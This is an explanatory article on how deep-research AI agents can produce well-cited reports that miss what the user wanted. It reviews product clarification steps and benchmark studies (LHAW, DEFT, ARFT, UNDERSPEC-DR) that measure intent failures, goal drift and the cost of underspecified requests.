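# When deep-research reports are well sourced but miss what the user wanted

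## How a request becomes a research report

A deep-research agent is a language-model system that takes a short request, plans searches, reads sources over many steps and writes a long report with citations. According to the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), Google released the first product under that name on December 11, 2024, followed by OpenAI on February 2, 2025, and the search company Perplexity on February 14. Anthropic, Alibaba and the French company Mistral now offer similar agents. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort more than 150,000 requests to Alibaba's agent, Qwen. It put 37.3% under science and technology and 17.2% under economy and business.

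In a hypothetical case from *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a product manager who works on AI types "give me a report about deep research agents". The manager wants only a comparison of closed-source commercial products. The agent returns a survey of academic methods, much of it about ReAct, a 2022 technique in which a language model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searches. Luo, Li and colleagues trained a model to ask users about their needs before the research starts.

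The manager's intent is what they want the report to do for them, including what they did not write down. Their request is underspecified because it leaves out information an agent would need to tell the report they want from other reasonable ones. Even if the sources support everything in the survey, it is an intent failure because it does not serve its user. A factual failure is a report that makes false claims or claims its cited sources do not support. A comparison of the right products with the wrong prices would be a factual failure but not an intent failure, though a careless report can easily be both.

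### The stages of a run

A run is one complete execution, from the user's request to the finished report. Fan and colleagues divide it into interaction with the user, investigation and synthesis. Each part involves decisions about what the user meant.

Luo and colleagues picture the manager's eight-word request as pointing to a very large body of information, such as memory designs, base models, and applications in finance or health care. The manager wants only a small part of it. An agent with a limited search budget also retrieves a small part, based on its default interpretation of the request, and the two parts may hardly overlap. Luo and colleagues illustrate this argument with a diagram but did not measure the overlap. The agent could in principle search widely enough to include what the manager wants, but they regard that as computationally intractable and recommend asking the user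 instead. Exhaustive coverage would also leave the manager to find the product comparison among everything else.

Some products then ask the user a clarifying question to fill a gap in the request. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, described how ChatGPT did this as of June 5, 2026. An intermediate model such as GPT-4.1 asks about preferences, goals or constraints. An intermediate model then combines the request and the answers into a longer, more detailed prompt, and the research model starts work from that prompt. The rewriting step can therefore build a misreading into the prompt before any search takes place. If it adds architectures, training methods and benchmark scores, the research model cannot detect that the manager never mentioned them. OpenAI warns developers that the research model expects a complete prompt and starts without asking for clarification.

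The system then makes a plan. According to Google's product page as of June 1, 2026, Gemini breaks a complex request into sub-tasks and works out which of them it can pursue at the same time. In the product manager's case, a plan with headings for architectures, training and evaluation would leave out prices and vendors' terms. If the user sees the plan, correcting it at this point takes almost no effort.

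The model then searches in a loop. It sends a query to a search engine, opens some of the results, looks for relevant passages and uses them to choose the next query. Alibaba's agent works in rounds and generates research goals and queries as it goes, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Deep research (Qwen-Deep-Research)*. Each query reflects how the model interprets the request. A first search for "deep research agent architecture" would mostly return academic papers, whose vocabulary and reference lists lead to more academic papers. In *Characterizing Deep Research*, Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) argue that the need to branch out over many concepts defines deep research better than the long report at the end does. If they are right, the agent copies an early misreading of the request into every branch of the search.

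In the last stage, synthesis, the model chooses what to keep, which headings to use and what to present as the main finding. A run that collected product documentation can still go wrong here, for instance if the model organizes the report by type of method and mentions the products only as examples. Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent* (version of August 16, 2026) advises developers to specify sections, data tables and a tone such as "technical" or "executive" in the request. The manager's request specifies none of these, so the model chooses them.

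### Why a misreading costs more than in chat

In an ordinary chat, the manager would see a few paragraphs about ReAct within seconds, type "no, the commercial ones", and lose almost nothing. Luo and colleagues contrast this with a research run that might spend 30 minutes browsing and reading. Run times vary widely. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* said in January 2026 that research usually took 5 to 10 minutes, and longer for complex reports. OpenAI tells developers to expect runs of up to tens of minutes, and Google Cloud stops its enterprise agent at 120 minutes. A wasted run also uses up part of the user's allowance. Google limits the number of research requests per day, and Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* warns that research can use up a subscriber's limits faster than ordinary conversation.

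During those minutes the user can do little to intervene. For *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight frequent users of deep-research products and asked each to run a task of their own and say aloud when they would want to step in. All eight wanted to steer the agent while it worked. One said they had noticed the research leaving the intended direction but could only "watch helplessly". Participants had to wait until the run ended to send a follow-up request, which started another long run.

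Pan and colleagues' sample was small, with eight people, two of whom had helped build such systems, and the products have since changed. As of November 27, 2026, OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* tells users that they can interrupt a run to refine its focus or change its sources. That helps only if they are watching and can tell that something is wrong. Several of the study's participants could not tell, because the progress display showed that the agent was searching or reading but gave too little detail about what. Gemini users may not be watching, since Google tells them that they can leave the chat and wait for a notification.

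Fan and colleagues sent the same 100 requests to four products and measured the length of the reports in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Gemini's reports averaged about 9,200 tokens, OpenAI's 6,900, Qwen's 5,500 and Perplexity's 1,200. OpenAI's reports also averaged 109 pairs of a claim and a cited source. These were 2025 versions of the products, and lengths may have changed since. A careful reader of such a report will probably check a few citations, find that the sources support the claims, and trust the whole report more, although none of those checks shows whether it answers the right question.

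The product manager would soon notice if the report surveyed only academic methods. But if it compared the architectures of commercial products when the manager needed prices and data-protection terms, the manager might read several thousand relevant-looking words before noticing what was missing.

### Why people leave things out

It would be easy to blame the manager for a lazy request. Library science has a more useful account. In 1968 Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, distinguished four levels through which a need passes before a librarian hears it. A teaching page from the University of Western Ontario lists them:

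- the visceral need, which is real but unexpressed
- the conscious need, a description in the person's own mind
- the formalized need, a formal statement of it
- the compromised need, the question as the person presents it to the information system

The manager might begin with a vague worry about competitors, then wonder which rival products matter. On reflection, they could say that they want those products compared on features and price, but they might still type only "a report about deep research agents". The agent receives only this compromised version.

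According to Taylor, a reference librarian works back from the request by finding out five things: the subject, the person's motivation, their personal characteristics, how the inquiry relates to the way the library organizes its files, and what sort of answer they anticipate. The manager's request supplies only the subject and the word "report". Knowing either the manager's motivation or the expected answer (a comparison of products) would have been enough to rule out the academic survey. Taylor's four levels are a conceptual scheme that he did not derive from data, so they help show where information is lost but not how often.

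In 1982, Nicholas Belkin and colleagues described the "anomalous state of knowledge", which a 2003 lecture slide from the National University of Singapore defines as a state in which users cannot specify precisely what would address their need. For example, a manager new to the field may not know that research prototypes and commercial products are largely separate topics with separate literatures, and so would not think to write "commercial". Summarizing earlier work, Luo and colleagues similarly report that present-day users often lack the domain knowledge or communication skills to state precise requirements.

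A user who only left out a detail can answer an open question from the agent, such as "What would you like to focus on?", but a user who does not know the field may need to see some options first.

### How current products confirm intent

According to ZenML's *Building Deep Research*, a software vendor's second-hand summary, Google's Gemini team deliberately chose to show users a proposed plan instead of asking follow-up questions, because users often don't know what to ask. The plan lays out the facets of the topic for them. In the January 16, 2026 version of Google's instructions, the user submits a request, receives a plan, edits it if they wish and clicks "Start research". Most users reportedly click start without editing anything, and if they haven't read the plan, their approval does little to confirm that it matches what they want.

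OpenAI uses both approaches. As of November 27, 2026, it says that ChatGPT "may ask clarifying questions" before research begins, and that it proposes a plan the user can review and change. Alibaba's Qwen agent relies on questions. In an example from the November 30, 2026 documentation, a user requests research on artificial intelligence in education, the model asks which uses to focus on, and the user replies that they mainly care about personalized learning. Alibaba Cloud says that this first step is required unless the developer turns it off, and that it keeps later searches from straying off topic.

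Mistral's *Deep Research*, as of April 17, 2026, says that the assistant will request more context if the query is too broad. This depends on the model recognizing that a query is too broad. "A report about deep research agents" could easily pass as specific enough because it names a definite subject.

According to Anthropic's help page of June 2, 2026, the user switches research on and asks something, and Claude begins searching. The page doesn't mention a clarifying question or a plan before the search, though it doesn't rule out that Claude sometimes asks first. Willison's February 2025 description of Perplexity is even less detailed. He says that the user submits a task and gets a report several minutes later, but not whether Perplexity confirmed anything with the user in between.

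The same company may also confirm what the user wants in its consumer product but not elsewhere. As of June 5, 2026, OpenAI's developer interface included neither the questions nor the rewriting, and left developers to add them. As of June 2, 2026, Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* included a plan review only if the developer enabled it. Google Cloud's enterprise version accepted only single-turn queries in August. A user who reaches an agent through another company's software may therefore get no chance to correct it, even if the original product offers one. Luo and colleagues found that even the question steps built into commercial products often fail to draw out enough of what the user wants.

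### How researchers score reports

Factual failure is the easier of the two to measure. Fan and colleagues pair each claim in a report with the source it cites, then score the pair 1 if the source fully supports the claim, 0 if it partly supports it and −1 if it doesn't support it. Sources fully supported the claim in 71% of pairs from OpenAI's reports, 69% from Qwen's, 56% from Perplexity's and 55% from Gemini's. The user's request isn't part of this calculation, so the manager's unwanted survey could reach 100%.

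A model judge, which is a language model that grades reports in place of a human, does the scoring. Fan and colleagues compared their judge's scores with the average scores of three human experts on 120 reports. On a quality scale from 0 to 4, the judge differed from the experts by 0.72 points on average. The researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions to match the experts on those same reports, so the agreement on new ones could well be worse.

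To make the score depend on the request, researchers use a rubric, a list of criteria for one task. A rubric for the product manager's request might require the report to compare named commercial products and give their prices. A rubric can detect an intent failure only if its author knew or correctly guessed what the user wanted.

Experiments on clarifying questions also need people to answer the questions, and recruiting them for thousands of dialogues is expensive. Many researchers instead use a simulated user, a language model that receives a hidden intent and replies as a person with that intent would. Luo and colleagues' simulated user answers from a list of intents that stays fixed throughout the conversation, but a person in Belkin's anomalous state of knowledge has no such list.

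## Recognising the ways a report can miss the user's intent

A working classification of intent failures needs at least six kinds. The product manager who wanted a comparison of commercial products but received a survey of academic methods encountered one of them. A careful reader can find signs of most kinds by comparing the report with the request.

| Kind of failure | Example | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
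| Wrong scope | A landlord in Ontario asks about limits on rent increases and gets a report on Canada as a whole. | The report covers other places, dates or groups of people than the user's. |
| Wrong referent for a vague term | The manager means products by "deep research agents" and gets a report on research prototypes. | The headings name different things from those the user had in mind, and the report never defines the term. |
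| Wrong purpose or audience | A patient asks about a new drug and gets a review suited to pharmacologists. | The report leaves technical terms unexplained, or recommends steps that its reader has no power to take. |
| Wrong form of deliverable | A user asks for a ranking and gets an essay on how one might rank. | The table, list or recommendation that the user asked for does not appear. |
| Stated constraint lost during the run | A user asks for studies since 2020, and half of the evidence is older. | A condition appears in the request but not in the later searches or the report. |
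| Unstated priority ignored | The manager cares most about data protection, which gets one paragraph in a long report. | The user's first follow-up question is about something the report barely covers. |

A report can miss the user's intent in more than one way at once. The manager's survey has the wrong referent, so it also fails the manager's purpose, because it doesn't compare the products the manager is choosing between. In such cases, it is most useful to name the mistake that caused the others.

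Anyone who compares the report with the request can find a lost constraint, because the request states it. Finding an unstated priority requires asking the user or someone who knows what the user wanted. Whether the remaining four kinds of miss can be found from the request depends on what the user wrote. For example, a user who has "since 2020" in mind may leave it out of the request.

### Early misreadings and later drift

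An agent can misread a request before its first search, or start correctly and lose track of the request over a long run. The finished reports may look the same, but a reader can usually distinguish the two failures by checking the log of search queries. To do this, the reader lists the conditions in the request and notes the first and last queries that reflect each one.

Suppose the manager had written "compare commercial deep research agents on price". If the log starts with "deep research agent architecture" and no later query is about price, the agent misread the request from the start. If it starts with "ChatGPT deep research pricing", moves to an article on how the product works and ends with "ReAct benchmark results", the agent drifted. If the log is full of price queries but the report has no prices, the agent lost the constraint during synthesis. If the product rewrites the request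 or draws up a plan, that text belongs at the top of the log.

The log is evidence rather than proof. An agent may leave "since 2020" out of a query and discard the older results afterward.

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), Zhan, Fan and colleagues automated a similar comparison. Their software splits a request into its smallest conditions and the agent's plans into single actions, then estimates which conditions each action serves. A condition that no action serves counts as neglected. In their example, a user looks for full-time jobs and the agent's plan leaves out "full-time". The software also counts actions that deviate from the request, and the researchers call both problems "intent hallucination".

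The researchers ran six systems on 100 requests. OpenAI's agent neglected 4% of the conditions, Qwen 11%, Perplexity 18%, Gemini 19% and an open-source agent from Salesforce 28%. In each of these systems, fewer than 4% of actions deviated from the request. The researchers could not measure either rate for Grok, because its web interface does not show its planning. They had picked requests that caused many errors in two other agents, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

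Their method is better at finding early omissions than drift. It pools the actions from the whole run, so a condition that the agent pursued only at the beginning still counts as addressed. Detecting drift requires keeping the order of the queries. Asking the user a question before the search can prevent an early misreading, but drift calls for a check during the run. The timing matters because the same answer from the user is more useful at some points than at others.

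### LHAW: removing information on purpose

Zhan and colleagues compare a run with the request as the user wrote it. To study what happens when a request leaves something out, a researcher has to know what is missing. So for *LHAW* (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows, 2026), Pu, Lee and colleagues at the data company Scale AI started with complete tasks and removed information from them.

The tasks came from three existing benchmarks: TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work in a software firm; SWE-Bench Pro, which involves repairing real code; and MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools. The researchers kept only tasks on which agents did reasonably well with full instructions, so they could attribute later failures to the missing information.

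A language model then marked the pieces of each task that one could remove and assigned them to four kinds:

- **Goal:** what to produce and what counts as finished. "Write the summary" leaves open which summary, for whom and how long.
- **Constraint:** the rules and limits that apply. "List top customers" does not say whether revenue or number of orders decides.
- **Input:** where the material comes from. "Use the latest dataset" does not say which dataset.
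- **Context:** the background needed to understand the task. "Send the report to the team" assumes that the agent knows which team.

Several of the intent failures in the table above match a type of information that Pu and colleagues removed. A missing time range or selection rule, which leads to the wrong scope, is a missing constraint. A missing file type or structure leaves out part of the goal, and an undefined technical term leaves out part of the context. An unstated priority has no match, because Pu and colleagues could remove only what someone had written down.

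The model also scored each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality, the harm a wrong guess would do, and for guessability, how easily an agent could recover the right value. The priority of a piece is its criticality × (1 − guessability). A critical output filename that the agent cannot infer has priority 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An equally critical input file that the agent could find by listing a folder has priority 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

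In one payroll task, the removal took out the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings. The agent still had the names of the attendance and salary files and the column headings for the result, so it could perhaps work out the rest. Pu and colleagues did not rely on their own judgment of whether it could. They had agents attempt each incomplete task several times and classified it by what happened:

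- **Outcome-critical:** every attempt fails.
- **Divergent:** at least one attempt succeeds, but the attempts end in different results.
- **Benign:** the agent fills the gap correctly and succeeds every time.

Pu and colleagues use the class "new task" for output that is valid but not what the user intended. All attempts reach the same result, which fails the original test, but a model judge finds that it completes the task as rewritten. In their example, a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses its age range, so an agent that lists every user has done what the rewritten request asks. Their separate "divergent" class means only that results vary from one attempt to the next, not that a sound report answers the wrong question.

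Pu and colleagues filtered out this class, which is the closest match to the manager's survey. It contained 18 of the 233 candidate tasks from TheAgentCompany, about 8%. The researchers also set aside what they call semantic ambiguity, where a request has several valid readings that each lead to a complete answer. LHAW therefore measures how much missing information hurts performance on tasks with a checkable right result, not how often agents produce a good report that the user didn't want.

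Running the same request several times can reveal a gap in it, but only if the reports differ. If three runs on the manager's request produced an academic survey, a product comparison and a history of search engines, the variation would point to a gap in the request. If all three runs produced academic surveys, there would be no variation to signal the problem, even though every report would miss what the manager wanted.

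The final benchmark has 285 incomplete tasks. Pu and colleagues gave each agent three attempts at a task and counted it as solved if one attempt succeeded. In a second condition, the agent could put questions to a simulated user who knew the missing information. The averages across models were:

| Benchmark | Complete task | Incomplete task | Incomplete task, with a user to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
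| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Access to a user helped on average in all three, but the agents did not get back to their original level. Most of the loss came from the outcome-critical tasks. On the MCP-Atlas tasks of this kind, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 100% to 14%, then rose to 76% when it could ask the user questions. It solved 95% of the benign tasks without a user and 85% with one. Some of the difference between the two kinds of task is expected, because Pu and colleagues sorted them by whether agents failed at them.

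The kind of missing information mattered too. On MCP-Atlas, the five models solved 75% to 92% of tasks that lacked context, but only 31% to 49% of those that lacked part of the goal, a constraint or an input. The percentages imply that only 12 tasks lacked context, so the result for those tasks is weak. Measuring how much an undefined term or a missing scope harms a research report would need a separate experiment.

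Vague wording could do more damage than missing information. On the 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% when the researchers deleted a detail and 19% when they replaced it with a vague phrase, such as "a specific shade of blue" for an exact color code. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase leads agents to make a confident wrong assumption, while a deletion may let them notice that something is missing. If the same holds for research requests, a term like "deep research agents" is risky because it looks complete.

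The models also differed in how readily they asked questions. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked the user a question in 97% of attempts, which raised the share of tasks it solved by 32 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of its attempts and gained 21 points. GPT-5.2 gained the least per question because it asked so many. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so the figures may be different now.

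### What researchers find in agents' reports and logs

Other researchers instead start from finished runs, describe what went wrong in each and group the descriptions into categories. These taxonomies cover research agents more directly than LHAW does, but most of their categories concern evidence.

In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues at the phone maker OPPO introduced a benchmark, FINDER, and a taxonomy, DEFT. FINDER takes its 100 tasks from an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch Bench. The OPPO researchers considered the original requests too brief, so seven experts expanded them with instructions on length, scope and format. The experts also wrote checklists, with 419 items in total, for grading the reports.

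The OPPO team built DEFT from about 1,000 reports. They used five language models from different companies to propose labels for the failures in records of the runs, then merged similar labels into 51 concepts. Three human experts then annotated samples over several rounds, discussed their disagreements and arrived at 14 failure modes, grouped under reasoning, retrieval and generation.

Three of the 14 mainly concern the request:

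- "Failure to understand requirements" made up 10.6% of all recorded failures. It covers reports that match the keywords of a request but not its goal.
- "Content specification deviation", meaning the wrong style, tone, format or cultural context, made up 10.7%.
- "Limited analytical scope", in which a report treats only part of the task, made up 0.9%.

By comparison, invented but professional-looking content accounted for 19% of failures and insufficient searching for 16%. Misunderstood requirements and deviations from the specification tended to occur together, which is consistent with an early misreading leading to the wrong kind of document.

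One request was for a table ranking the world's top ten research groups in quantum networks, with the databases and the weight of each indicator specified. An agent called AFM explained in detail how to do the ranking but didn't name or rank any groups, which is the wrong form of deliverable in the classification above. Another request was for a complete engineering plan for a vibration-isolation system, but OpenAI's o3 Deep Research covered little beyond the hardware and the choice of sensors.

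*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the second taxonomy, ARFT. The agents it covers carried out whole scientific studies, including the experiments, which is more than a deep-research agent does. The researchers turned published papers into 100 tasks, each of which describes the state of a field and an unresolved problem but withholds the paper's findings. Eight combinations of a model and its surrounding software attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs.

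Human experts read complete runs, including code and data files, and grouped the failures they found into 45 patterns. An AI agent then checked all 800 runs for these patterns and found 12,712 instances. On a sample of 50 runs, its labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

"Metric misalignment", choosing a measure that doesn't reflect the real objective, occurred in 68.1% of runs. "Frame-lock", getting stuck in a narrow set of hypotheses, occurred in roughly a quarter, judging from the published totals. Fei and colleagues are less confident in the labels for frame-lock and related patterns, which depend more on an annotator's judgment than labels for mismatches between a report and its code.

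Fei and colleagues illustrate frame-lock with a study of battery wear. The agent opened the paper behind the task and acknowledged its method, which diagnoses wear from voltage curves, but then investigated how wear depends on operating conditions. The experiment was complete and reproducible, but they write that it "answers a question nobody asked". When the agent reviewed its own work, it criticized a secondary result and did not reconsider its choice of question.

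ARFT also includes "goal drift", a gradual departure from the user's objective. In the example, an agent obtained a usable result from a simulation, decided its measure was flawed, and kept rebuilding the simulation until the run ended without a report. Fei and colleagues report that such drift was rare in their runs and that most misalignments were present from the start.

Another error analysis seems to contradict this. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), Yu, Tang and colleagues ran two open research agents on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench. They read a sample of the logs and defined three kinds of error: neglecting contradictions between sources, making claims the evidence doesn't support, and "goal drifting". GPT-5 then labeled all the runs.

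The study found goal drifting in 51 of 100 runs by Open Deep Research, and in 30 of those it found no other error. The other agent, Step Deep Research, drifted in 7 runs but made unsupported claims in 80. The two agents used different underlying models, so the comparison does not show whether the software or the model caused the difference.

Definitions probably explain part of the disagreement about drift. Yu and colleagues describe goal drifting as developing while an agent accumulates material, but they identify it by a report that departs from constraints or formatting in the original instruction. Their scheme has no category for a request that the agent misread at the outset. A judge that noticed a mismatch could record it only as drift, so the 51 runs may include early misreadings. The order of the search queries in each run could show whether the agent misread the request at the start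 or drifted later.

The frequencies in these studies are not directly comparable. The OPPO team reports shares of all failures, while Fei and colleagues and Yu and colleagues count the runs in which a failure occurs. A run can also contain several failures, so a rate of 10.6% in DEFT does not mean that agents misunderstood 10.6% of requests.

### What an annotator cannot see

The OPPO team concludes that current agents have more trouble gathering, combining and verifying evidence than understanding tasks. This conclusion applies to requests in which experts have already filled in many of the missing details.

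In one FINDER task, for example, the original request is for a paper on how interaction with AI influences relations between people. The expanded version comes from someone who is "not a tech expert", wonders how talking to chatbots might affect friendships and family life, and asks for the good and bad effects in simple terms. A scholarly paper would satisfy the original request but not the expanded one. Another expert could just as reasonably have expanded it for a psychologist or a lawmaker.

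An annotator who had only the short version would find nothing wrong with the scholarly paper. The expansion therefore makes some intent failures visible, but it also makes them less likely, because the agent receives the same added instructions. DEFT's 10.6% is the share of misunderstandings that remained after the experts had written down much of what a user would normally leave out.

The checklists go slightly further because the experts could include relevant requirements that the request did not mention. The systems passed between 45% and 72% of the items. These figures do not separate neglected instructions from expectations that the agent had to guess, and those expectations came from experts who did not need the report to make a decision.

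In one of ARFT's examples of metric misalignment, the source paper measured prediction error, while the agent measured gaps in digital technology use between small firms of different sizes. The task description withheld the paper's findings, so the agent may have had no way of knowing which measure the paper used. If so, it failed to guess a hidden target rather than misreading its instructions. The published rate of 68.1% does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

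None of these methods would detect a problem with the survey produced for the manager's original request, "give me a report about deep research agents". An annotator using DEFT would have no reason to record a misunderstanding, because the survey is about deep research agents. Yu and colleagues' judge would find no drift, because the survey stays on its subject throughout. Zhan and colleagues' software would extract one condition, the topic, and find that the agent's searches served it.

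Pu and colleagues' approach comes closest, because it starts from a complete request and records what is removed. If the manager had first written "compare the commercial products" and a researcher had then deleted those words, an annotator could use the record to see that the survey was the wrong result. But if every run produced a similar survey, the filter for new tasks would probably discard the case. To count the survey as a failure, an annotator needs a record, never shown to the agent, of what the manager wanted.

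## Testing what an incomplete request costs

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) kept such a hidden record of the original intent for almost 900 research questions. They removed details from each question, gave agents both versions, and scored both answers against the complete question. Their framework, UNDERSPEC-DR, is the most direct test yet of whether well-sourced reports can miss a user's intent.

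### What users added to their requests

To find out which details people leave out, Wen and colleagues recruited three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science. For two weeks, the three asked DR Tulu questions from their own work. This agent is a small open model that Shao, Asai and colleagues trained to write long answers with citations (*DR Tulu*, 2025).

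The participants checked each answer. If it fell short, they reworded the question and tried again until they got a satisfactory one. The agent could not take follow-up messages, so each attempt had to stand on its own. This produced 203 pairs of a first and a final query, and in 176 of them the final query contained information that the first one lacked. Two members of the team labeled the additions independently, compared their labels and settled on three categories:

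- **Scope:** the time, place, population or domain. It was missing from 45% of the 176 first queries.
- **Terminology:** the precise name of a technique, substance or other technical concept. It was missing from 37%.
- **Preferences:** what the user expects of the answer, such as criteria, a comparison or a format. They were missing from 33%.

The categories cover 94% of the 176 pairs, and 21% of the first queries lacked more than one kind of detail. The product manager's request would fall in that 21% because it omits both the scope (commercial products) and the preference (a comparison).

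These percentages come from three people in technical fields, and patients or product managers may leave out other things. The participants shared only questions that DR Tulu failed to answer satisfactorily at the first attempt, so the pairs do not show how often people write incomplete requests. They also wrote each final query after reading at least one report, so it may include terms they learned along the way or express a need they did not have at the start. Even so, such pairs record real intent better than most test data and could serve as test items.

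### Removing the same details from test questions

Wen and colleagues then removed these kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks. They used 500 random questions from ResearchQA, all 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, and questions from ScholarQA-Bench, which covers scientific literature. Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) had generated the questions in *ResearchQA* from survey articles in 75 fields, keeping only those that experts could understand without further context and that left little room for different good answers. This makes them suitable here, since the test needs questions that are complete before any detail is removed.

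GPT-5.4 mini first checked which kinds of detail a question contained, then rewrote it without them. It deleted scope and preferences, and replaced technical terms with everyday ones. In a question about painkillers and brain hemorrhage, for example, "NSAIDs" became "pain relievers". For a fully reduced version, it made all the applicable changes at once. This produced 1,922 reduced queries, spread unevenly across the kinds of detail. Among the ResearchQA questions, 274 had a scope to remove, but only 27 had a preference.

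To check whether the reduced queries resembled real ones, the team applied the same procedure to the participants' final queries. They paired each result with the participant's real first query and asked GPT-4o to identify the artificial one. It was right 58% of the time in one round and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. Two of the researchers also read the benchmark variants and corrected 6% for naturalness and 8% for terms that were still too specific.

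The test shows that the wording passes for human writing, at least with GPT-4o, but not that real users leave out as much detail as the fully reduced version does. The instruction for that version was to "remove all the important details", whereas most participants had left out only one kind.

### The measure

Let q be the complete query and q′ the reduced one. The cost of the missing detail is

Δ = E[ S(a(q′); q) − S(a(q); q) ]

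Here a(q′) is the agent's answer when it receives only q′, S(a(q′); q) is the score of that answer against the requirements of q, and E is the average over all queries that contained the detail. Δ is the average change in score when the detail is removed, with both answers judged against the complete query q. A negative value means that the answers to the reduced queries serve the original need less well on average. If the judge scored those answers against q′ instead, the manager's academic survey could get full marks.

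One ResearchQA question is about the advantages and safety of nebulized tranexamic acid after tonsil removal. Patients inhale this drug as a mist to control bleeding. DR Tulu's answer to the complete question covered how well the drug controls bleeding, whether it spares patients a second operation, how to treat children, and when to call a surgeon. It scored 0.833. When the question no longer mentioned tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood from the lungs, and some about nosebleeds. That answer scored 0.417, so Δ for this question is about −0.42.

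A ResearchQA rubric has up to eight items, and the judge gives each 0 to 4 points. The two scores are consistent with a six-item rubric, with 20 of 24 points for the complete question and 10 of 24 for the reduced one. An accurate paragraph about lung bleeding gets no points on an item about care after tonsil surgery.

Wen and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge for all three benchmarks. Yifei and colleagues compared an older judge, GPT-4.1 mini, with human experts. The model's ratings of single items correlated with the experts' at 0.63, and it gave full marks about twice as often as they did. This leniency matters less here than in a ranking of agents, because it raises both scores and largely cancels out in the difference between them.

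### What each omission cost

The agents were DR Tulu, GPT-5.4 with the same search tools, and Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba. The table gives their average scores out of 1. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the score on the complete query.

| Benchmark and agent | Complete query | No preferences | No scope | Vague terms | Fully reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
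| **ResearchQA** | | | | | |
| DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.694 | 0.615* | 0.565* | 0.294* |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.610 | 0.496* | 0.466* | 0.449* | 0.215* |
| Tongyi | 0.840 | 0.763* | 0.681* | 0.624* | 0.334* |
| **ScholarQA-Bench** | | | | | |
| DR Tulu | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.431 | 0.438* | 0.308* |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.524 | 0.495 | 0.489 | 0.496 | 0.377* |
| Tongyi | 0.438 | 0.414 | 0.357* | 0.395 | 0.207* |
| **DeepResearch Bench** | | | | | |
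| DR Tulu | 0.457 | 0.441* | 0.407* | 0.358* | 0.258* |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.391 | 0.387 | 0.359* | 0.325* | 0.214* |
| Tongyi | 0.431 | 0.423* | 0.390* | 0.350* | 0.259* |

Full reduction lowered the score of every agent on every benchmark. DR Tulu lost the most points on ResearchQA, where it fell 63%, from 0.791 to 0.294. The smallest relative loss was GPT-5.4's 26% on ScholarQA-Bench. Removing the scope alone, or making the terms vague, significantly lowered scores in seven of the nine cases.

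The fully reduced queries probably overstate how much an ordinary omission lowers scores. About 500 ResearchQA questions yielded 539 versions with a single kind of detail removed, so most questions contained only one kind. If full reduction merely combined these removals, DR Tulu's score should have dropped by around 0.2 points on average. It dropped by 0.5, presumably because GPT-5.4 mini followed the instruction to remove all the important details literally and cut much more. The columns for single omissions are a better guide to what happens when a user forgets to mention a country or doesn't know the technical term.

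Removing preferences lowered scores less, and the drop was significant in only four of nine cases. Wen and colleagues therefore advise users to focus on scope and terminology. But removing a preference can lower a rubric score only if some rubric items depend on that preference. Most ResearchQA items check for a certain finding, explanation or citation, so a long essay would score the same on them as a short comparison table with the same facts, even if the reader needed the table. The DeepResearch Bench criteria include how well a report follows instructions, and the loss there was also small, at most 0.016 points. The form of the answer may matter more to the product manager, who needs a comparison in order to choose, than it did in either benchmark.

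Wen and colleagues also conclude that agents trained specifically for deep research depend more on complete requests than GPT-5.4 does. Their evidence is that higher-scoring agents generally lost more points, but an agent that starts higher has more points to lose. As a share of its starting score, GPT-5.4 lost more than both specialized agents on ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench, and less only on ScholarQA-Bench.

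### When an omission does no harm

Results vary widely between questions, which the averages don't show. Another ResearchQA question is about how sodium hydroxide improves the ability of zeolite, a porous mineral, to purify biogas. The reduced version replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent". DR Tulu still discussed sodium hydroxide and zeolites, and added other bases and minerals. It scored 0.844, compared with 0.594 for the complete question.

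The remaining words, about chemical activation and biogas, were presumably enough to lead the agent back to the same materials. Removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question about methotrexate for eczema also left the score unchanged at 1.0, since the answer discussed severe cases anyway. But when "a fungus" replaced the name of a species that traps worms in nets, the answer covered other fungi, including mushrooms, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

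Pu and colleagues call this property guessability. Tranexamic acid treats several kinds of bleeding, so nothing in the reduced question pointed to tonsils. Wen and colleagues caution against reading the zeolite case as advice to write vaguely. The gain in that case was 8 points out of 32 on the rubric, and two runs of the same request could also differ because agents search and write differently each time.

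### Whether the citations held up

Citation precision is the share of cited documents that support the claims they are cited for. Between complete and fully reduced queries, it went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. Across both agents and all four kinds of reduction, the changes ranged from −2.9 to +4.7 percentage points, and none was significant.

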